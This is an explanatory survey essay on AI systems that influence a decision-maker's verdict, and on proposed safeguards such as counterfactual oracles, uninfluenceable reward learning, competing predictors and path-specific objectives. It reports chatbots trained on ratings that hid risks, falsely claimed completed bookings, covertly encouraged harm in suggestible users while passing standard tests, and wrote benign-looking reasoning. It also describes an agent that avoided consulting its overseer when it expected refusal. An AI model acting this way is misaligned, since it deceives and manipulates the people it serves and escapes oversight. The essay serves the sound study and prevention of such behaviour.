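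In one set of conversations, a user was deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. This experiment is the closest to the valley, because the chatbot changed an undecided person's verdict by choosing what to tell her. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup was unrealistic.

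In another set, the user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. When the researchers used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users might never notice this steering, although they would eventually have discovered that the booking didn't exist.

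This happened even when few users were suggestible. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the chatbot learned to recognize them from context and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model. Such tests would be even less likely to reveal habits an AI had learned from a single commander.

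The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. This is weak evidence about the chatbot's aims, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answers. But it does suggest that a developer who checked the reasoning for malice would usually find none.

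The experiments show what a chatbot can learn if some users reward harmful influence, but not how many real users do, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The results also came from conversations of one or two turns. When the researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, the training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly.

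### Evidence from real users

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge, within a few minutes, whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After the model was trained with RLHF, the share of answers the evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly rose. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 points for one version of the reading task and by 18 for programming.

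These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that much of the evidence may be explained by major bugs, which made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. Williams and colleagues had cited the same study to make their own simulations more credible, so the critique weakens their case too. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Micah Carroll also helped write the simulated-user study and the paper on changing preferences, so he had little reason to want the evidence to be wrong.

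Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at ordinary use instead. They had an AI system analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In one hypothetical example, which resembles the valley, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest, and a discussion with an AI pressures her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above the forest. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

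Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average where users had apparently acted against their values, often with signs of regret, but above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users didn't know the beliefs were false. A commander who had adopted a slanted view of the valley might likewise thank her AI.

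These ratings show that some real users reward conversations that may mislead them. They don't show that the users would have rated a more careful answer lower, because nobody offered them one. Nor do they show that any chatbot learned from such ratings to influence people.

The same study tested one step toward that second claim. Developers often train a preference model to imitate human ratings, then use it to grade a chatbot. The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite replies that make the user's judgments for them. They then used a standard preference model to select the best reply from larger and larger samples. This search is much like the one through ten paths, but it didn't change the share of such replies much. At least on these prompts, the preference model had no strong preference for the search to amplify, and it didn't discourage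 such replies either.

### A predictor that learns only from past data

An AI may have no incentive to steer if developers train it on a fixed archive of the commander's past decisions, including what she read and in what order. Its outputs during training can't change the archive, so it can reduce its error only by matching what she did. It would learn to predict 0.1 for one reading order and 0.8 for the other, and would gain nothing from preferring either. Krueger and colleagues classify this kind of training as having no incentive to shift the data.

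This is a good reply to Sharadin's worry, because training can reinforce changing people's preferences only if the system scores better after changing them. The reply fails once developers add decisions the AI has influenced to the training data, or compare versions of the AI by how they perform in use. Krueger and colleagues warn that offline training is a fragile way to keep an incentive hidden if developers don't know they are relying on it.

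An AI without this incentive can still influence the commander by accident. If a human aide arranged her reading to get projects approved, an AI that learned to imitate the aide would do the same. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless think an AI with no incentive to change people's preferences is often better than one with an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

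A harmless predictor can also become part of a system that steers. Suppose the developers connect it to a planner, a program that searches for the course of action with the best predicted result, and make the commander's approval the planner's goal. The predictor reports its true estimates of the chance that she approves, 0.8 if she reads the engineers' dossier first and 0.1 if she reads the dossiers in the other order, so the planner gives her the engineers' dossier first. To prevent this, the developers would also have to change how the planner's goal depends on her verdict, perhaps by having the planner learn her wishes through a process that its actions can't influence.

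## Can the choice among possible verdicts be taken away from the AI?

An AI that chooses among several accurate forecasts, or among several fair reading orders, partly decides what happens to the valley. Any useful answer will influence the commander, so some researchers accept that influence and try to take the choice away from the AI.

### Grading only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent AI can only answer questions, but at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" has no reason to give that answer, because it gets no reward for any answer that a person reads.

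In the valley, the AI would write down its forecast, and a random device would decide what happens next. Usually the AI gets no reward and shuts down, and only then does the commander read the forecast. Occasionally, say once in a hundred times, the device hides the forecast from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event, E. The commander then reads the dossiers in an order settled by a coin and gives her verdict, and an automated system grades the forecast against it. If S is a proper scoring rule, p is the forecast and y is her verdict, the reward is

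I_E × S(y, p),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The AI can earn something only when nobody hears p, and then p can't affect y. Its best answer is P(A | E), the probability that she approves when she hears no forecast, which is the baseline of 0.45. This also removes the incentive to exaggerate that Oesterheld and colleagues found in announced forecasts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. If investors saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error on unseen predictions fell to zero, but the predictions that investors saw stayed wrong. For example, a company that would have earned 6 if nobody saw the prediction earned 7.8 when investors saw a prediction of 6. For that company, only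 a prediction of 10.5 would have been correct once investors saw it.

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. The answer assumes that nobody reads the forecast, but the commander does read it, and she knew she would when she asked. If the baseline is also 0.45 for the commander whose reaction function is 0.56 + 0.2p, the oracle's forecast is 45%, and after reading it she approves with probability 0.65.

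This is a good objection if she wants to know what will happen. It has less force if she wants to know what she would have decided without the AI, because she is asking about the unread case. Warnings are another exception. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems (2021)* points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want the predictions to be self-defeating. For example, a warning that the dam will burst is successful if it leads her to repair the dam.

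The oracle's practical requirements are harder to meet. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people read are reliable only if the unread answers are graded well. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. Likewise, if the AI forecasts what the commander would conclude after ten years of reflection, she has to reflect for ten years after an erasure. She also mustn't ask a second oracle in the meantime, because the first might anticipate this and forecast what she will decide after hearing the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world in which the AI plans. This removes the wait, but also the graded verdicts that could expose a bad forecast.

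Hiding the forecast doesn't help if the AI has another way to influence the commander. If it also arranges the dossiers, it can put the residents' on top, which makes her verdict easier to predict and so improves the AI's score whenever an erasure occurs. The design works only if something other than the AI, such as the coin in this example, controls the reflective path.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. They warn that this design works worst for questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. A question about the suggestible commander's verdict is of this kind. If the AI may say only "20%" or "80%", either forecast becomes true once she hears it, so the AI's choice between them still determines her verdict most of the time.

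### Making the right goal a fact about the world

An AI that learns what the commander wants while acting for her can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this with the example of a child who asks one parent which career to choose and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor," it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

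The valley case can have the same structure. Suppose the AI must carry out whatever the commander decides, and it scores 10 for flooding the valley if she approves and 1 for finding water elsewhere if she refuses. Its expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 if she reads the engineers' dossier first, and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 if she reads the residents' first. The AI will obey her in both cases, but it has a strong reason to get her to approve the flooding.

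Armstrong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learning process. Let h be the complete history of what the AI does and observes, and let π be its policy (its rule for choosing actions). A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h).

- A process is riggable if the AI's policy can change which reward function it learns on average.
- A process is unriggable if that average, Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R, is the same for every policy, and remains so from any later point in the history.
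- A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on what the world is like. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where μ ranges over the possible environments. The AI's history is then only evidence about which environment it is in.

If the parents always agree, the child learns the same fact about the family from either one, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent independently has an even chance of saying "banker" or "doctor," the process is unriggable, because asking one parent rather than the other doesn't change the odds. But the child still influences the result, since its choice of parent determines its career whenever the two disagree. The commander's reflection is riggable, because the AI can change her likely verdict by choosing the reading order. If the order made no difference to her verdict, the process would be uninfluenceable, but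 the AI would then have no choice among verdicts to take away.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an AI will play white or black at chess, and the AI's goal is for its own color to win. Before the toss, the AI can swap the two goals without swapping the colors, so that it would want its opponent to win. Each goal has a 50% chance with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The AI swaps them anyway, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

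Riggable processes can also make an AI wasteful. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point whichever career it ends up with. The child still asks her, because it gets 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an AI to choose an action that is worse under every goal, and that for any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions makes this happen. An AI in the valley might similarly delay the residents' letters for a month, even though the delay would hurt the town whatever the commander decided.

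Their repair uses a counterfactual, which they explain with an envelope that contains the AI's goal. An AI that must pursue whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. Suppose it must instead pursue the goal the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the AI on. Writing the note no longer helps, because the AI's own note is no evidence of what someone else would have written. More generally, the designers specify a default policy, and the AI's goal is whatever it would have learned by following that policy, which makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

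Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair on a small grid where an AI could visit either parent and then collect money or a stethoscope, at a cost of 0.1 per step. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. These are the rewards each AI earned by that standard:

| What the parents say | Ordinary AI | Repaired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker," father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
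| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary AI walked over to the mother and asked her, even though it already knew what she would say, because only her actual words could settle its goal. In the second, it avoided both parents and took the money. It could predict that they would say "doctor," but as long as it didn't ask, it could keep treating banking as half of its goal. An obedient AI with the same flaw would avoid consulting the commander exactly when it expected her to refuse. In the third case, the ordinary AI asked the father because he was closer.

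But the mother's answer was correct only because the researchers had chosen a default policy that leads to her. The AI would have been just as unable to influence a default that led to the father. In the valley, the designers could tell the AI to do what the commander would have decided if an aide had put the engineers' dossier on top, or the residents', or had flipped a coin to choose between them. The AI couldn't influence any of these defaults, yet they give different approval probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.45.

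Even with the coin as the default, the AI might not act on the more likely verdict. It can never find out how a coin that nobody flipped would have landed, so it has to weigh both possibilities. With the scores above, and zero for doing what she would have rejected, flooding the valley has an expected score of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, and finding water elsewhere has 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. The AI therefore floods the valley, although she would more likely have refused. To prevent this, somebody has to decide how much obeying a refusal is worth compared with obeying an approval.

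### Setting predictors against each other

The commander could ask the AI what would happen under each plan and decide for herself, instead of asking it to forecast her verdict. A single AI graded on accuracy may still mislead her. Othman and Sandholm, whose example Hudson (2024) uses in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the commander always picks the plan that looks best.

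In the valley example, suppose she wants the plan most likely to end the water shortage. Flooding has a 50% chance of ending it, and digging wells has a 25% chance. The AI's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. If the AI is honest, she picks the flood and its expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the flood has only a 20% chance, she picks the wells, and its honest forecast for the wells has an expected score of −0.56. Lying raises the AI's expected score because the result of digging wells is easier to predict and nobody checks its forecast for the flood.

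Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and subtract from each one's score the average score of the others. With two AIs, this is

S₁ = s(p₁) − s(p₂),

where s is a proper scoring rule. A more predictable outcome now gives neither AI an advantage, because it raises both scores equally. Hudson also has the commander decide "optimistically," which means that she uses the more favorable of the two forecasts for each plan and then picks the best plan.

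Suppose both AIs claim that the flood has a 20% chance. She chooses the wells, and their scores cancel out. But either AI could do better by telling the truth. She would then choose the flood, and the honest AI's expected score would be −0.69, compared with −0.92 for its rival. Overstating a bad plan's chances doesn't help an AI either, because she might choose that plan, and an honest rival would then score higher. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no AI can gain by changing only its own forecasts, she picks the plan she would pick if she knew the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes and predictors alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition achieves this.

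Hudson also tested the idea in simulations with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition became very accurate about the actions the simulated decision-maker took, because they influenced those actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting. Competing models kept improving on both counts. Hudson also took a model that had already learned to manipulate and trained it against a slightly different version of itself. The manipulation faded faster than when the model just lost any benefit from it.

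The proof assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves predictors with different information to future work. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, so a predictor can still influence which dish the professor orders. An efficient search can handle a long list of actions, but someone still has to notice that the choice of dish matters and include the dishes in the list.

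The main difficulty for the commander is that Hudson assumes a decision-maker with complete and fixed preferences over outcomes, which she lacks. If she already knew how to weigh a family's home against a neighbor's water, competing AIs could give her honest facts to decide with. But they can't tell her how she would come to weigh the two. If the "actions" are reading orders and the "outcome" is her verdict, the AIs will honestly report probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, but she can't choose between the reading orders without knowing which verdict she prefers.

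Competition can even make things worse if both AIs announce forecasts of the verdict. Suppose the suggestible commander reacts to the average of the two forecasts, and both AIs forecast a 20% chance of approval. She would then approve with probability 0.2, so both forecasts would be accurate. If one AI switches to 100%, the average rises to 60% and she approves with probability 0.61. The expected squared errors are then about 0.39 for the AI that switched and 0.40 for the other, so the AI that switched wins by pushing her away from its rival's forecast. This doesn't contradict Hudson's theorem, which covers forecasts of what follows from a decision, not forecasts of the decision itself.

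### Reporting a range fixed by a rule

Heitzig thinks people consult an oracle because they want it to influence them. But several self-consistent answers usually exist, and Heitzig worries that a capable AI could learn to exploit whatever it uses to pick one. In Heitzig's preprint, the AI reports a set of probabilities that a rule determines in advance, so it has nothing left to pick.

The rule has to say when a set is self-consistent. Let C be the set the AI reports, and let f(C) be the probability of approval after the commander hears it. If C is just the number p, then f(C) is the familiar g(p). Requiring only that f(C) lie somewhere in C is too weak. Both 20% and 80% would pass in the valley, and so would "anywhere from 0% to 100%." Heitzig's requirement also takes into account that someone who hears a range may settle on part of it and act on that. A report is strongly self-consistent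 if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

In words, whichever part of the report she adopts, the resulting probability is in the report, and every probability in the report results from her adopting some part of it. One of these parts is the empty set, which stands for getting no answer, so every strongly self-consistent report contains the baseline.

Many reports may meet this requirement, but one of them is contained in all the others. Let F(C) be the set of all the reactions on the right-hand side of the equation. If C grows, F(C) stays the same or grows, because a bigger set has more parts. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees a smallest set with F(C) = C. This set, called the least fixed point, is the one Heitzig wants the AI to report. If forecasts don't affect the commander, it contains only the ordinary probability.

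The least fixed point can be a strangely scattered set of numbers, so Heitzig also considers reports that must be unbroken intervals. Under two conditions, the interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that the AI reaches by starting at the baseline and applying the reaction function g repeatedly. First, g must be continuous and never decrease. Second, announcing a range must never produce a reaction outside the span of her reactions to the single numbers in it.

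The suggestible commander's reaction function always increases, so it meets the first condition, and we can assume she meets the second. The process starts from her baseline of 0.45 and settles at 0.20, so the AI reports the interval from 0.20 to 0.45, an answer that is true both before and after she hears it.

The baseline determines which fixed point the process reaches. A baseline of 0.49 would give an interval running down to 0.20, and a baseline of 0.51 would give one running up to 0.80. But the baseline itself depends on the reflective path, even if the AI's rule and the reaction function stay the same. Shuffling the 41 individual documents instead of the two dossiers lowers the baseline to about 0.12, and the interval then runs from 0.12 to 0.20. If the engineers' dossier comes first 60% of the time, the baseline is 0.52 and the interval runs from 0.52 to 0.80.

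Heitzig offers a variant for people who think it unfair to ignore the other fixed points. It reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every fixed point. For the valley, that is the interval from 0.20 to 0.80. It no longer matters which side of 0.5 the baseline falls on, but the answer is much less specific. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

Neither interval settles whether to flood the valley without a decision rule. An AI that floods when approval is more likely than not would leave the valley alone given the first interval, since all of it lies below one half. The second interval includes probabilities on both sides of one half, so somebody would need to add another rule, such as leaving the valley alone unless the whole interval is above one half.

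Heitzig's example shows that an unrestricted set can be untidy. For the founder who asks about her startup's chances, the fixed points are 10%, 80% and 90%. Her baseline chance is 40%, and ambiguous answers pull the outcome back toward it by unsettling her. The least fixed point covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. The variant gives a range of 10% to 90%, and if she heard that range, her chance of success would be about 41%.

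The interval theorem doesn't cover commanders who resist forecasts, but Heitzig's rule still gives an interval for them. For the mild contrarian, whose probability of approval is 1 − p, a baseline of 0.45 gives the interval from 0.45 to 0.55, if we again assume that ranges don't provoke extreme reactions. For the defiant commander, whose reaction jumps at 50%, the interval is 0 to 1. This interval is correct, because a forecast can push her toward approval or away from it, but it is useless as advice.

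The AI still has to estimate f, which could bring back its discretion. Only the report it makes gets a real reaction, so nobody can check its estimates of the reactions to other reports. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. It could matter a great deal in the valley, where an AI that nudged its estimate of the baseline from 0.49 to 0.51 would move the whole interval to the other side of one half. Heitzig's remedy is to have a trained network estimate the reactions and a separate search apply the rule, with no training signal from the chosen report back to the network.

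### Separating the predictor from the selector

That division resembles the "Scientist AI," a proposed system meant to understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes the aim as high intelligence with limited goals and limited means of acting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical argument. Its design has a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, ordinary code that decides what to release.

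The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and its training may not reward it for the consequences of its answers. Developers also may not choose between versions of the Predictor by how well they did in use. The records keep "someone claimed X" separate from "X is true," so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. It would treat the engineers' dossier as evidence of what the engineers claim about the valley.

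When a forecast could affect its own subject, the Scaffold queries the Predictor about what would happen if a particular number q were released. It looks for a fixed point, a number that would still be accurate after its release. In the valley, the Predictor can report that 20%, 50% and 80% all qualify, but the Scaffold selects among them using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no number qualifies, the Scaffold can release one that comes close.

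How much the Scaffold releases then depends on the definition of harm. It releases 20% if harm means that families lose their homes, and 80% if harm means that the town runs out of water. Bengio and colleagues say that people must define the harmful event, and that how to do so is a very difficult question which they don't resolve.

Heitzig proposes the least fixed point as a criterion for this step because it needs no judgment about harm. The Scaffold would have to release a set instead of a single number, which it isn't designed to do. The rule would also hide a value judgment that the harm criterion makes visible. Residents can read a definition of harm and object that it ignores their homes, but they are less likely to notice that their side lost because somebody chose to shuffle dossiers instead of documents.

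Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, but their argument covers only harm that requires many coordinated errors. In their example, an AI checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgments for each user. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The valley requires only one forecast, which doesn't have to be wrong.

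They support their case with a symmetry condition on training, which they illustrate with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The probability of moving up equals the released forecast whenever that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range fulfills itself. A Predictor that meets the condition can't steer the number toward, say, +5 from both sides, because any pull toward +5 must come with an equal pull toward −5. The condition works here because up and down are interchangeable. Approval and refusal usually aren't interchangeable for a commander with known habits and opinions, so the condition probably offers her little protection.

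### Who fixes the rule, and when

All of these designs need instructions from people before they can start. A counterfactual oracle needs somebody to arrange how the commander will reflect when she hears no forecast. Uninfluenceable learning needs a default policy, and Heitzig's interval needs a baseline. Competing predictors need a list of actions and somebody who already knows which outcomes are better. For a verdict on the flood, people mostly have to specify how the commander would reflect if the AI had no influence on the process. That includes deciding which documents she may read, how to settle their order, whether she should visit the valley, and when she has thought for long enough.

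They also have to decide it early. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which means a lot has to "be sorted out rigorously in advance." They add that somebody must define the terms in the instructions, even words like "asking" and "parent." For example, if an AI must respect what the commander would conclude after talking to the residents, somebody must define whether a phone call counts as talking to them.

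Fixing everything early limits a commander who is still learning. Halfway through the dossiers, she may realize that she needs to hear from a hydrologist who isn't on the list. Letting her add people gives the AI a reason to influence whom she adds, but forbidding it means she has to finish a reflection she already considers inadequate.

The people who write the rules can also steer the verdict. An official who wants the flood might propose that the engineers' dossier come first 60% of the time, on the plausible grounds that engineers know more about water. That would raise the baseline above one half. The town would be safer if it adopted one rule for all future disputes before anyone knew about the valley, because nobody could then choose the rule for its effect on the flood. A coin flip adopted this way would give a baseline of 0.45 that nobody had aimed for, but the town would still have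 to explain to the families in the valley why a coin should settle the reading order.

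## Can manipulation be defined precisely enough to forbid it?

Deciding in advance how the commander should reflect takes a lot of work and limits her once she starts. The town could instead leave her reflection open and let the AI advise her, forbidding only manipulation. Most people could apply that rule to a human aide without a definition. But an AI that can present the valley in thousands of ways needs a definition that specifies which of them the rule excludes.

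### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, even between two people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing definitions by four ingredients and finds problems with each.

An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its score in training. In the valley, influence raises the score whether developers grade approval or accuracy. But an AI may never act on such an incentive, and it may pick up manipulative habits without one by imitating what people write on the internet.

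Carroll and colleagues say an AI acts with intent when its behavior comes from reasoning or planning about how that behavior serves an objective. One sign of intent is that the AI adapts when its actions start to have different effects, which is why it helps to imagine swapping the effects of the two dossiers. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in a real system. But if the definition leaves intent out, an AI that stumbled on a harmful trick once while trying things at random would count as a manipulator. Under the philosopher Baron's middle position, a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it, which describes an AI graded on approval rather well.

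Manipulation, unlike persuasion, is covert. If the commander knows how the AI is influencing her and agrees to it, the AI is persuading her; if she knows and doesn't agree, it is coercing her. But this distinction doesn't specify how much she has to know. She can see that the AI handed her the folders, and may know that their order matters, without knowing why it chose that order. The AI's developers may not know either. Asking her whether the AI influenced her is unreliable, because people tend to say yes to such questions.

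Harm is supposed to separate bad influence from good. On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Applying this to the commander requires knowing whether the flood was a good idea. Some researchers therefore drop harm and treat all deliberate influence as manipulation, but a ban on manipulation would then cover software that chooses the order of a student's math exercises, because the software is meant to change what the student believes.

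An AI that is required to tell the truth can still manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real plane crashes to keep you from boarding a plane.

### What she would want if the AI did nothing

A more exact approach compares the commander with a version of herself whom the AI left alone. Max Harms, who works on AIs that accept correction, suggested this as a stopgap in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). The AI would be penalized for moving her values away from what they would have been if it had done nothing. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) quotes Harms's own complaint that this discourages the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

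Penalizing the AI by how much it changes the commander's probability of approving the flood can penalize an honest warning more than steering. Suppose the AI discovers that the rock under the planned dam is porous and the dam would fail. Telling the commander lowers her probability of approval from 0.45 to 0.02, so the penalty is 0.43. Putting the engineers' dossier on top to get the flood approved raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.80, so the penalty is only 0.35.

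Byrnes raised the same kind of objection, that plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that the stopgap concerns values, not plans. For example, an AI may tell someone that the store is closed, even though they will then stay home, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about the suffering of pigs. Byrnes agreed that he had perhaps overstated his case.

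This means the warning about the dam doesn't count as manipulation. The commander cares about homes and water as much as before, and has only learned that the plan won't work. Harms relies on dividing the mind into one part that models the world and another that judges how desirable its possible states are, and the commander's new belief that the rock is porous belongs to the first part.

The reading order is harder to classify. The engineers' dossier might lead her to approve by making her care less about homes, which is a change in values, so the penalty applies. Or it might lead her to dismiss the residents' letters as special pleading, which is a change in what she believes about the letters. An AI could steer her the second way without incurring the penalty. The commander's values are also still forming. She came to the flood without a fixed view of how much a house matters relative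 to a water supply, so it is unclear what a penalty on changing that view would measure.

The values the commander would have if the AI did nothing are also a strange thing to protect. If a construction firm has been flattering her for months, those are the values the firm is giving her. An AI that must keep her values close to them can't help her see through the flattery, even if she asks it to.

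### Where she would arrive by herself

Byrnes considers using a different baseline, what the person would eventually conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. The AI counsels her if it moves her toward that conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away. This correctly classes the warning about the dam as counsel, because the commander would have tested the rock herself given enough time.

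In the flood case, the definition depends on the verdict in dispute. If the commander would approve after some good reflections and refuse after others, putting the engineers' dossier on top is counsel relative to the first group and manipulation relative to the second. Byrnes similarly questions whether the result of such a reflection is well defined, whether a person with infinite time would go crazy, and how many people would reach true beliefs.

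Even if every good reflection ended in approval, the definition would still depend only on the direction in which the AI pushed the commander. Suppose the AI got her to approve by making her stare at a hypnotic spiral. Because good reflection would also have led her to approve, this would count as counsel, but most people object to being hypnotized even into a correct opinion.

### Removing the reason to influence her

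Perhaps the AI's objective should not favor any particular conclusion by the commander. Researchers can make this idea precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what.

A diagram of the valley case needs four nodes: the AI's decision about which dossier goes on top, the commander's verdict, the delay, and the AI's score. An arrow runs from the decision to the verdict. Another runs from the decision to the delay, because the engineers' dossier is ready today and the residents' letters will take a week to collect. The verdict and the delay each have an arrow to the score.

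Tom Everitt and others use such diagrams to find what they call instrumental control incentives. Roughly, an AI has such an incentive over a variable if being able to set that variable separately from everything else could change its expected score. A diagram with a single decision allows this incentive exactly when a route of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score. In the valley, the route runs from the reading order through the verdict to the score. The route exists whether the developers reward approval or accuracy, because both scores depend on her verdict.

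Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose to cut the route during training. They call a part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and if deliberate meddling can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. They don't try to reward the right beliefs. Instead, they score each action a as

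U(a, Z(ā)),

where U is the AI's usual score, ā is a default action, and Z(ā) is the state that the delicate part would have been in after the default. The AI gets full credit for everything it achieves by other routes and none for what it achieves by changing Z.

Suppose the commander's verdict is the delicate part and the default is a coin flip between the two reading orders. If an AI earns a point when she actually approves, its expected score is 0.8 with the engineers' dossier on top and 0.1 with the residents'. If it is scored instead on the verdict she would have given after the coin flip, its expected score is 0.45 either way. Only the delay then gives the AI a reason to prefer one order.

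Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The repaired agent is scored as if the person stays where he is, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. The repaired agent responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but doesn't cause them in order to raise its score.

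The same flexibility is useful for forecasting. Once the engineers' dossier is on top, however it got there, the AI can take its position as given and correctly report a 0.8 probability that the commander will approve.

But the engineers' dossier will still be on top. The residents' letters would take a week, the AI loses points for delay, and it no longer has any reason to care how the reading order affects the commander. The valley probably floods anyway, although this isn't steering, because the AI didn't choose the order for its effect on her verdict.

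Farquhar and colleagues anticipate this. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also "stable," meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but not if they fumble at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. A commander's verdict isn't stable if changing the order of two folders moves it from 0.1 to 0.8.

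They also found an unstable case in their own experiments, which used Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommendation system. In that simulation, users grow more interested in whatever they see. Cutting the route slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it couldn't stop the drift, because even recommending articles at random caused some.

The default action also matters, as it did for an AI that learns its goal by asking one of two parents. If an AI had to decide whether to hire a demolition crew before the commander made up her mind, it would plan for her approval under one default and for her refusal under another.

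### Why a good teacher isn't indifferent

Cutting the route also removes the AI's reason to warn the commander about the dam. Suppose the AI's score would fall sharply if the dam burst. A warning would prevent the burst by changing her verdict, but the score is calculated as if her verdict were what it would have been had the AI kept quiet, so the warning doesn't raise it. If the AI loses points for time spent, and the warning takes even a minute, it scores higher by staying silent.

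An AI ordered to report every relevant fact might just attach the geological survey as an appendix, since it gains nothing by making sure the commander reads it. Byrnes thinks this is a general problem. In his view, the most important use of a very capable AI is to discover truths about the world, above all about how to make still more capable AIs safe, and explain them to people. He doubts that the kind of AI he studies could explain anything new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. He wants it to be like "a disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and thinks hard about how to correct them. Such an AI would be trying to change people's beliefs, which are closely connected to their desires.

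One commenter on his post suggests a compromise in which the AI would try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments it has found, but wouldn't try to influence their conclusion. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI wouldn't press them further.

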